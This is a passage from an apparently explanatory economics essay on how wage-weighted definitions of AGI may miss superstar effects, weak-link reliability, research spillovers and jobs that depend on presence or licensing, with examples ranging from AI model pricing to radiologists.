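The model also fits some changes over time. Chief executives' pay and the market value of large American companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the model on later years. Company values fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

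This is moderately good evidence that company size affects pay, but weak evidence about talent. Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% by fitting their model to data on pay and company size, so the figure depends on the model's assumption that companies compete for talent. Other economists think executives use their influence over boards to overpay themselves. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this view implies the average American chief executive "steals" about 80% of their pay, but they accept that such influence has played some part.

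If economic weights are based on salaries, a high weight may reflect how much a person's decisions affect rather than how unusual their abilities are. The salary may also fall if those abilities can be copied. If every company could run a copy of the best chief executive, companies would no longer have to bid against one another for that person, and the price would fall towards the cost of running a copy, even though the companies would still have the better management.

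### Work spoiled by one weak step

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described the opposite kind of work. The theory takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out the equipment that workers use, Kremer's formula is:

expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

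Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time, or one who always adds a flaw that lowers its value by 5%.

Because the q's multiply, small differences in reliability compound. A ten-step project succeeds about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. A worker who is about 4% more reliable at every step delivers about 51% more finished projects. Kremer assumes that extra workers can't make up for poor quality, so two mediocre chefs can't together produce one excellent meal.

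The theory also explains why a worker's wage can depend on how reliable their colleagues are. Suppose a product worth $100 takes two steps to make. If the first step is 90% reliable, raising the second from 50% to 90% adds $36 to expected output. If the first is 50% reliable, the same improvement adds $20. Companies with reliable staff therefore bid more for other reliable staff. Kremer gives this as one reason why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. An index that weights secretaries by their pay would partly measure the quality of the lawyers they work with.

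Mistakes matter more late in a process because they destroy more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. An AI that handles the early stages well may still be a poor choice for the last stage.

### Best attempts and worst attempts

How much peak performance matters depends largely on whether people can discard failures. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, so a hundred failed attempts do little harm. But if a pharmacist makes a fatal mistake with one prescription, filling the others perfectly doesn't make up for it.

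Suppose an erratic AI system produces a brilliant result on 10% of attempts and a useless one otherwise, while a steady system produces an acceptable result on 99% of attempts but never a brilliant one. If a problem needs one brilliant result, the erratic system has a 99.5% chance of solving it in 50 independent attempts, and the steady system will never solve it. If 50 prescriptions must all be acceptable, the steady system has a 61% chance of getting them all right, and the erratic system has almost no chance. The 99.5% figure is probably too high for real AI, because a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason.

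Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a good one. A computer can check a formal proof in moments, but a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was good. Checking also helps with multi-step work. If a ten-step project is 95% reliable at each step and nobody finds mistakes until the end, each success requires 16.7 steps of work on average. If someone checks every step and repeats only those that fail, the average falls to 10.5. Software can save the work after each step, so AI may avoid Kremer's problem more often than a factory, provided that checking is accurate and takes little effort.

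The same economy can contain both patterns. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the economist Charles Jones combined production in which one weak input can greatly reduce output with consumers who switch easily between finished goods. A car with faulty brakes is nearly worthless however good its engine is, but a buyer can ignore every bad car and choose the best. (Whether similar weak links limit the whole economy is a separate question.)

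### What a lead in AI is worth

AI seems well suited to superstar economics. A company can run as many copies of its best model as it has chips for, so one model could in principle serve an entire market. But the company, like the best singer, can charge only for how much better its model is than the alternatives.

Suppose a project is worth $1,000 to a client if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. The best model succeeds at 99% of steps and a rival at 95%.

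| Project | Expected value with the best model | Expected value with the rival | Most the client would pay extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | $990 | $950 | $40 |
| Ten steps | $904 | $599 | About $305 |

A small lead is therefore worth much more on long projects, at least when nobody checks the steps along the way. If the rival improves to 99%, the extra payment falls to zero, but the client still gets $904 of value from the longer project. The developer's revenue can therefore change even when the model's usefulness does not.

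How long a lead lasts depends on the rivals. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so many companies can sell access to the same one. Only their developers and licensed partners can offer closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures measure how long ago a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. Developers may have had equally good private models earlier.

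Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the shorter estimates may slightly overstate open models' abilities.

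### Prices and market shares

Customers pay a substantial premium for closed models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* lists prices from 19 June 2026 of $30 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) for GPT-5.5, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $4.10 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model needs, which may differ between models.

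The premium is easier to interpret when the models are about equally capable. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was only about 25% in January 2025, rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may care about brand, privacy and support. If customers do care about brand, that would fit Adler's explanation of stardom, but these data can't show how much of the premium his explanation accounts for.

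The discount was smaller in at least one later comparison. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Open models can also become more expensive. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August. Mozilla supports open-source software and so has an interest in the comparison, but it also reports that Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which implies that Fable's professional work would win about 63% of their comparisons.

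By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open, according to Mozilla. But shares of usage and revenue can differ widely. In an earlier study of the same marketplace, described by MIT Sloan, closed models handled nearly 80% of tokens and cost about six times as much as open ones. If that price ratio applied to all usage, closed models received about 96% of spending, and they would still receive about 72% if their share of tokens fell to 30%.

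OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers, so neither set of shares describes the whole market, but they show that the lead is hard to keep. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of usage peaked at 50% in early 2025, before Google took the lead with just over 40% by the middle of the year. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year.

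Prices for any fixed level of ability also fall very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level on five benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. A developer can charge a premium for new abilities, but soon needs newer ones to keep doing so. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that closed models make more valuable tasks possible, and that the cost of those tasks collapses once an open model can do them.

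### Who pays for the best model

How much customers will pay for a slightly better model varies greatly between tasks. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the models used for programming had an average score of 0.51 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and only $0.17 for translation. Models scoring above 0.7 were available, but about 90% of usage involved models that scored 0.6 or less, so the strongest model apparently wasn't worth its price for most of this work.

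Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This is weak evidence that demand barely responds to price, because expensive models also tend to be better. Demirer and colleagues compared daily prices for the same model from different providers and found that a 10% price cut raised usage by a little over 10%. Their method removes differences in quality, but switching to a cheaper provider of the same model is much easier than giving up the best model.

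Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that users with low-value tasks will choose cheap open models, while those with high-value tasks will keep paying for premium ones. A closed developer's best response is then to cut prices for the users in between.

Even a large price ratio between two models may not matter if the difference in dollars is small. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on treatment decisions for cancer patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and cost $20.68 to run through the whole test, while the open model GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 and cost $3.73. Sonnet cost 5.5 times as much for a score 14.5% higher, but the difference was only about $17, which is trivial if it improves even one patient's treatment. Neither model scored high enough to suggest that a hospital could leave these decisions to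 it.

The best models' lead can also be larger on harder tasks. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 1.8 times as high as Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kan and colleagues found that at the very low end of the price range, no model was both cheaper and better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A price premium therefore depends on both the value of the result and whether the customer's work is hard enough for the better model's advantage to matter.

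### What a wage-weighted average hides

Peak performance matters most when people can make many attempts, recognise the best one and use it widely, as in drug discovery and much of mathematics, software design and entertainment. A few inventions may also produce most of the benefits of research. A wage-weighted average gives no extra credit for beating people by a wide margin, and that omission matters a lot in this kind of work.

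Wages include some of the value that stars create, but often only what they can charge for being better than their competitors. In the recording example, the best singer earned less than a tenth of what the music was worth to her fans. Benchmarks that use an occupation's median wage leave out even that income, because the median doesn't change when the top earners make more.

Reliability matters more in payroll, dispensing medicines and keeping computer networks running, where one failure can outweigh many successes. An average can hide a weak step in this kind of work. A job with ten steps at 95% reliability has the same average as a job with nine perfect steps and one at 50%, but the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 50%. Weighting by wages can hide the problem further if the weak step is normally a low-paid worker's job. If a surgeon earns $400,000 and the technician who sterilises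 the instruments earns $50,000, a robot that could replace only the surgeon would cover 89% of their combined wages, but the hospital couldn't operate safely without someone to do the technician's work.

For other jobs, an average works reasonably well. If a company has 10,000 old invoices to label and can easily correct mistakes later, a system that labels 95% correctly has done about 95% of the work. Two slower systems can also do the work of one fast system, which isn't true of Kremer's chefs.

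Most occupations probably combine these kinds of work. A lawyer can draft an argument ten times and file the best version, but may lose the case by missing one deadline. The lawyer's salary covers both tasks, so a benchmark designer can't tell from the wage weight which task needs one excellent attempt and which needs a system that never fails.

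## Whether researchers' wages understate the value of research

In the recording example, the best singer's fans gained far more than she earned. The gap between pay and value may be even larger in research, because many people who benefit from a discovery never pay for it. If so, weighting science by scientists' wages makes it count for too little in a definition of AGI.

An employer has no reason to pay more for research than it expects to earn from it. Suppose a company's chemist finds a cheaper way to make fertiliser, which saves farmers $10 million a year. The company can charge for part of the saving until rivals copy the method. If it earns a total of $2 million this way, it would have paid at most $2 million for the discovery, even if farmers keep saving money for decades.

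The gap between researchers' wages and the value of their research widens when the benefits take longer to arrive. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of general relativity, which became essential to satellite navigation many decades later. A company that wants a 10% annual return values a $1 million benefit 20 years away at about $149,000 today.

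Much of research's value may also come from a few large successes. Suppose 100 research projects cost $1 million each. Ninety produce nothing, nine produce $2 million each and one produces $500 million. Together they return $5.18 per dollar, but without the best project, they would return only 18 cents. Salaries can't reflect this difference, because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm whose partners' first ratings of start-ups hardly predicted the returns, and they expect basic research to be even less predictable. Studies of famous inventions don't solve the problem, since they leave out the failures.

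### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American business, excluding farms, between 1948 and 2001. He based this on how much profit margins rose when productivity grew faster. Innovators seemed to keep about 7% of the gain at first, and Nordhaus assumed that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals catch up. At that rate, it would be about 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten, while customers would continue to benefit. The paper's other estimates of the overall share ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

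Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is good evidence that customers get most of the surplus from innovation, but it doesn't show how far researchers' wages fall short of the value of research. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment. If a company spends $1 million on research and earns just enough to justify the expense, it adds nothing to the 2.2%, although it has paid its researchers in full. So we can't conclude from the figure that research is worth 45 times what researchers earn.

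It is more useful to compare what the same research returns to the company that pays for it with what it returns to society as a whole. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found that the return to society was at least twice the private return. They had to separate two effects of one company's research on others. Companies working on similar technology can learn from it, while companies selling similar products may lose customers to it, and a sale taken from a rival is a gain for the innovator but not for society. The researchers used patents to measure how similar two companies' technologies were, and sales to measure how directly the companies competed. To check that research caused these effects, they looked at what happened when tax incentives for it changed.

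Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used data up to 2015 and a larger sample of 1,985 companies. They estimated the social return to R&D at 58% and the private return at 14%, a ratio of about four to one, but they call this part of their analysis rough. The sample includes only companies that hold patents, so it leaves out universities, where the benefits of research probably spread most widely.

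### The return on all research spending

Jones and Summers treat the whole economy as one research project, so they don't have to trace each benefit to its source. Their totals include failed projects, copying and customers taken from competitors.

Suppose the United States stopped all research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumed where it had left off. It would save that year's R&D spending, normally 2.7% of GDP, but every later advance would arrive a year late. Output per person normally grows by about 1.8% a year, so if research causes all of that growth, people would be about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would otherwise have been.

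To compare a single saving with a permanent loss, Jones and Summers convert the loss to its value today. At a discount rate of 5%, losing 1.8% of GDP every year forever is equivalent to losing 0.018 / 0.05, or 36%, of one year's GDP now. Dividing the 36% by the 2.7% gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research. In general:

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the growth that a year's research causes, r is the discount rate, and x / y is research spending as a share of GDP. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit falls to $9.50.

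The baseline is probably too high, because new ideas take time to spread and often require new equipment. The table shows what happens when Jones and Summers change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include businesses' net investment | $5.30 |
| Costs include all growth in capital per worker | $4.00 |

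Other corrections raise the figure. For example, GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer, and including that value raises the baseline to between $15.80 and $31.90, depending on how much people value health. Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is reasonable.

These are averages over all existing research, so they don't show what a large increase in research would be worth. If researchers pursue the best ideas first, or duplicate one another's work more as their numbers grow, an extra dollar spent on research will return less than the average dollar. This matters for AI, which could increase the amount of research enormously.

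### The case for automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research is much less important than AI companies' leaders suggest. They accept that an AI used only to automate research could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think automating all other work would be worth more, even after AI outperforms people at everything.

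US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research. Research therefore explains only about 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

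Erdil and Barnett also estimate that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They calculate that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour. If a company can't charge for most of the benefits of its discoveries, it has less reason to buy AI to make them, so the spillovers that make research more valuable than its price also shrink the market for AI that does research.

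This conflicts with Jones and Summers less than it seems to. Erdil and Barnett compare the total value of research with the total value of other labour, while Jones and Summers measure the benefit per dollar. Even if a dollar spent on research were worth several times as much as a dollar spent on other labour, other labour could still contribute more in total because there is so much more of it.

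If research adds 0.4% a year, Erdil and Barnett's growth figure, instead of 1.8%, the formula above gives a benefit of (0.004 / 0.05) / 0.027, or about $3 per dollar. With a ten-year delay, it would be about $1.80. Research is still worth more than it costs, but by much less.

The underlying disagreement is about how much growth to credit to research. When an office buys computers, Erdil and Barnett credit the productivity gain mainly to the purchase, although somebody first had to invent the computer. Jones and Summers rely on the standard theory that buying more of the same equipment eventually stops raising output, so lasting growth needs new ideas. By that reasoning, 20% probably understates the long-run importance of research. But 100% is too high for formal R&D, because some improvements come from ordinary workers finding better ways to do their jobs.

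### Whether AI will automate research early

In their essay, Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have automated many routine jobs. Of the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six, such as writing grant applications, need reasoning alone. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks, and together they account for 40% of the total when tasks are weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. The other eight tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes.

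The labels are their own guesses, and some look dated. For example, they labeled planning and directing studies as beyond the reach of pure reasoning, but AI agents can do much more of that work now than when GPT-4.5, the model they used to label tasks in other research jobs, was new. However, agents still need a robot to prepare a tissue sample.

Critics of the essay reply that AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research early, even if laboratory science takes longer to automate. The companies understand the work, have detailed records of it and face few rules about who may do it. Failed attempts also do less harm in research than in surgery.

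Pay gives them another reason. If an AI worker costs $300,000 a year to run, it can profitably replace a researcher who earns $1 million but not a clerk who earns $60,000. This advantage might not last long, though. The cost would have to fall fivefold to match the clerk's pay, which would take less than eight months if it fell thirteenfold a year, the rate Epoch found for a fixed level of ability on several benchmarks.

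Critics also argue that exceptional ability matters more in research than in most jobs. A brilliant researcher may discover something that a hundred competent ones would miss, while exceptional ability only lets a claims clerk process claims somewhat faster. This is plausible, but it matters less if researchers have to wait for experiments to test their ideas.

The point about strategic value is harder to answer with growth figures. A government might care more about a lead in chips, cyberattack or military technology than about a larger gain in GDP from automating shops and offices. Erdil and Barnett's accounting leaves out this strategic value. Strategic value is a reason to weight research by its consequences, but it doesn't show that research contributes more to the economy than they say.

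### Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI research might be an exception to all these estimates, because automated researchers could improve AI software. The same chips could then run more and better automated researchers, which could improve the software again. Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of computing power would probably end this process early, since researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas.

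How early depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research. For comparison, they cite a 2014 study that put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7.

A standard formula shows what 0.7 would mean. Let E be research effort and C be computing power, each as a multiple of today's level, and suppose the two are equally important at the start:

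speed of research = (½ × E^(−0.43) + ½ × C^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

The table shows how much faster research would go if effort increased and computing power stayed the same.

| Research effort | Speed if elasticity is 0.7 | Speed if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times today's | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.7, even infinitely many AI researchers would speed up research only fivefold without more chips, but if it is 1, the speedup has no limit. The argument therefore depends heavily on an estimate taken from factories, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that AI research could be different.

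They add that decades of automating programming and laboratory work haven't caused an explosion of scientific progress. This evidence is weaker than it was, because AI now does far more of the work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. More experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress, but they suggest that a shortage of computing power hasn't yet stopped AI from speeding up this part of the work.

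Critics also point out that AI could help design better chips, which would ease the shortage. Erdil and Barnett answer that producing more chips involves a long chain of suppliers, so AI would have to spread through much of the economy first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics needs no laboratory and little equipment, so it is a good place to look for early automation. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that it also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.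 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original version the day after the announcement.

The best-known price attached to this result is the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered in 2000. The prize doesn't measure the result's value, because the institute offered the same amount for each of seven very different problems to encourage mathematical research. It also hasn't awarded the money. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer check alone doesn't meet the institute's rules, which require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

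Salaries don't measure the value of the research either. Suppose 100 mathematicians earning $120,000 a year had each spent a tenth of their time on the hypothesis for 50 years. Their work would have cost $60 million, or 60 times the prize, without producing a proof. That figure measures their effort, and it would be the same if the hypothesis were unimportant.

Some people doubt that the proof is worth much. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one hasn't. If they are right, most of the value will come later, from mathematicians who work out why the proof succeeds. But their view seems too strict, because the many results that mathematicians had already derived by assuming the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Weighing this benefit against understanding requires a judgement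 that no market has made.

The proof also bears on the dispute about timing. In the same month, Hong found that the best new models still fell short of the standard for employees at Epoch's office. AI therefore helped solve perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics before it could reliably do ordinary office projects, which is some evidence against the order that Erdil and Barnett predicted. It isn't strong evidence about research in general, because mathematics consists largely of the abstract reasoning that they expected AI to be good at. Alpöge also guided the search, so AI didn't do a mathematician's whole job.

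### More ideas than scientists can test

In most sciences, somebody has to test ideas in the physical world. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who said AI saved them time overall saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research.

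But about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking AI's work, Codreanu told Scientific American. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The time savings may therefore be higher than a typical scientist's.

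Slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose reasoning and writing take 40% of the time in a medical research project and laboratory work takes the other 60%. If AI made the reasoning and writing instant, the project would still take 60% as long as before, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. To go ten times as fast, it would need quicker experiments too. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

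Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than average, and the study does not estimate how large the speedup will be. Liao and colleagues also warn that gains in some tasks may have limited effects if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

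The survey supports Erdil and Barnett's view that research tasks depend on one another. It also means that better reasoning is worth less in a laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test, unless the AI is good at choosing which to test first.

### Reweighting research

The 20-to-1 ratio makes it easy to see how far a correction for spillovers would change a wage-weighted definition of AGI. Give research labour 1 unit of weight and other labour 20. If a dollar of research pay deserves k times the weight of a dollar of other pay, then:

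research's share of the total = k / (k + 20)

| Multiplier for research (k) | Research's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 33.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% |

A multiplier of 3 roughly matches the return implied by Erdil and Barnett's growth figures, 4 is the ratio that Lucking and colleagues found, and 5 is Jones and Summers's conservative estimate. All three give research several times the weight that its wages suggest but leave at least 80% on other work. Research reaches half of the total weight only at the top of the range that Jones and Summers consider reasonable.

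These multipliers are approximate because they come from returns on research spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. The calculation also values other work at exactly its pay. But a good teacher, or a nurse who prevents an infection, also benefits people who don't pay for the work. If ordinary work were worth twice its pay on average, a multiplier of 10 would give research 20% of the total instead of a third.

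An AI that could do only the reasoning shouldn't get credit for all of research either. With a multiplier of 5, and if reasoning is 40% of the work, it would get credit for 8% of the total. Even that may be too high where experiments are the bottleneck.

If an AGI has to outperform people at work that makes up more than half of the weighted total, then at any multiplier below 20, a system that did everything except research would pass and one that did only research would fail. Correcting for spillovers would therefore rarely change the verdict on a very broad or very narrow system, though it could decide a close case. Even if AI research alone received a multiplier of 20, its share would rise only from about 0.1% of wages to about 2% of the weighted total.

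## Paid work that depends on presence, trust or responsibility

Wages can cover presence, trust or responsibility as well as finished work. A lifeguard earns the same on a day when nobody needs rescuing. A client may want a therapist who is a person, and an engineer who signs the plans for a bridge is accountable if the bridge collapses. An AI might match a therapist's advice or an engineer's plans without supplying everything the customer is paying for.

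Official statistics don't separate what workers are paid for presence, trust or responsibility from what they are paid for the finished work. They can only show total earnings in jobs where presence, human contact or responsibility is important, and that total overstates how much of the pay is for those things. A plumber, for instance, has to be in the house, but the customer is paying for a working tap.

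### Being there

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET surveys of workers to estimate how much of the economy could continue during a lockdown. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as working outdoors every day, spending most of the time walking or running, or depending heavily on handling objects. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs usually paid more, so they accounted for 46% of wages.

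Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with a clear obstacle to working from home. Their method classed 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible while schools were teaching online. Without teachers, the share of jobs would be about six percentage points lower. But the estimate was close to the result of a survey they cite, in which 35% of American respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020, during the pandemic.

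The shares seem to have changed little since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and pay for May 2025. If we apply Dingel and Neiman's figures for 22 broad groups of occupations to these data, people could do about 37% of jobs from home, and those jobs account for about 47% of wages. This assumes that remote and on-site jobs within a group pay the same.

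Remote work has become much more common since the pandemic. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, analysed nearly 600 million job advertisements in five English-speaking countries and describe the shift as enduring. But they counted a job as remote if it offered at least one remote day a week, so the employer may still need the worker on site for the other four.

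### Dealing with a person

Dingel and Neiman's data also give a rough measure of how much paid work involves human contact. Occupations in which working directly with the public was very important accounted for 22% of jobs and 18% of wages. In occupations with 8.6% of jobs and 6.3% of wages, it was the only condition that ruled out working from home.

These figures are too broad to measure how many customers want a human. The method classed travel agents and telephone operators as unable to work from home, probably because they deal with the public, although Dingel and Neiman themselves thought people in both jobs could. Many travellers are also happy to book through a website.

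Professional sport is a clearer case, since few fans would pay to watch a machine throw a ball faster. But the United States employs only about 15,000 athletes. They earn $206,180 on average, and their combined pay is about 0.03% of US wages.

Care is a much larger field. Home health and personal care aides are the largest US occupation, with 4.3 million workers. Because their pay averages only $36,120, they account for 2.8% of jobs but 1.4% of wages. Clients may value an aide's company, but they also need help with washing and dressing, so it is hard to say how much of this pay is for human contact.

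### Answering for the result

Responsibility is easiest to count where the law requires a licence, which a government agency awards to give someone legal authority to do a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of employed people have a licence. The table combines the Bureau's figures with pay in 2025 and Dingel and Neiman's estimates.

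| Occupational group | Average pay | Share of US wages | Jobs people could do from home | Workers with a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | $145,260 | 14.9% | 87% | 18.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners | $108,700 | 9.8% | 5% | 71.3% |
| Computing and mathematics | $120,080 | 5.8% | 100% | 6.4% |
| Education | $67,540 | 5.7% | 98% | 48.3% |
| Construction | $65,360 | 3.9% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Installation and repair | $63,320 | 3.6% | 1% | 18.8% |
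| Healthcare support | $40,800 | 3.0% | 2% | 33.4% |
| Legal | $139,510 | 1.7% | 97% | 59.8% |

If licensed workers earn the average for their group, they receive about 24% of all US wages. The true share is probably higher, because the licensed jobs in a group often pay more than the unlicensed ones.

But many jobs carry responsibility without requiring a licence. Only 18% of managers have a licence, but a manager may lose their job over a bad decision that somebody else carried out. Managers receive almost 15% of wages, and there is no good estimate of how much of that is for taking the blame rather than making good decisions.

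Presence, human contact and responsibility also overlap. A nurse has to be at the bedside, reassure frightened patients and hold a licence, so adding the three shares would count the nurse's pay three times. If licences are spread evenly within each group, about three-fifths of licensed workers' pay goes to people who also have to be on site. Jobs that require a worker to be on site, hold a licence or both would then make up about 63% of wages. The remaining 37% would go to unlicensed people who could work from home, many of them managers and office staff.

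### The case of radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do their tasks better than them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that his forecast was only about analysing images.

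AI has become much better at analysing medical scans. Wu (2026) explains in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that software can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some systems can draft a preliminary interpretation.

AI tools don't always save radiologists time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are real. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist quoted in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), compares current tools to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as a normal car. Software that helps with writing may be more useful. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist,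 told Quiroz-Gutierrez that software from his company, Rad AI, saves radiologists nearly an hour a shift by writing the conclusions of their reports, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Radiologists are paid to advise other doctors and monitor patients as well as read scans, and some carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be liable if an AI missed a tumour. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

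Hinton was clearly wrong about the need for new radiologists. But their rising numbers and pay are weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, because hospitals would still need many radiologists for their other work even if software read every image perfectly. These trends also don't show whether the payment rules, the other tasks or growing demand did the most to protect the profession.

Radiologists' total pay is also uncertain. Official figures put 26,770 radiologists at an average of $381,530, for a total of $10.2 billion, or 0.09% of US wages, but they exclude the self-employed and partners in unincorporated practices. A 2025 study reported by WFTV put the number of practising radiologists at about 37,500. If they all earned the $571,000 average, the total would be $21.4 billion, about twice the official amount. A wage-weighted index based on official data may therefore give too little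 weight to professions whose members often own their practices.

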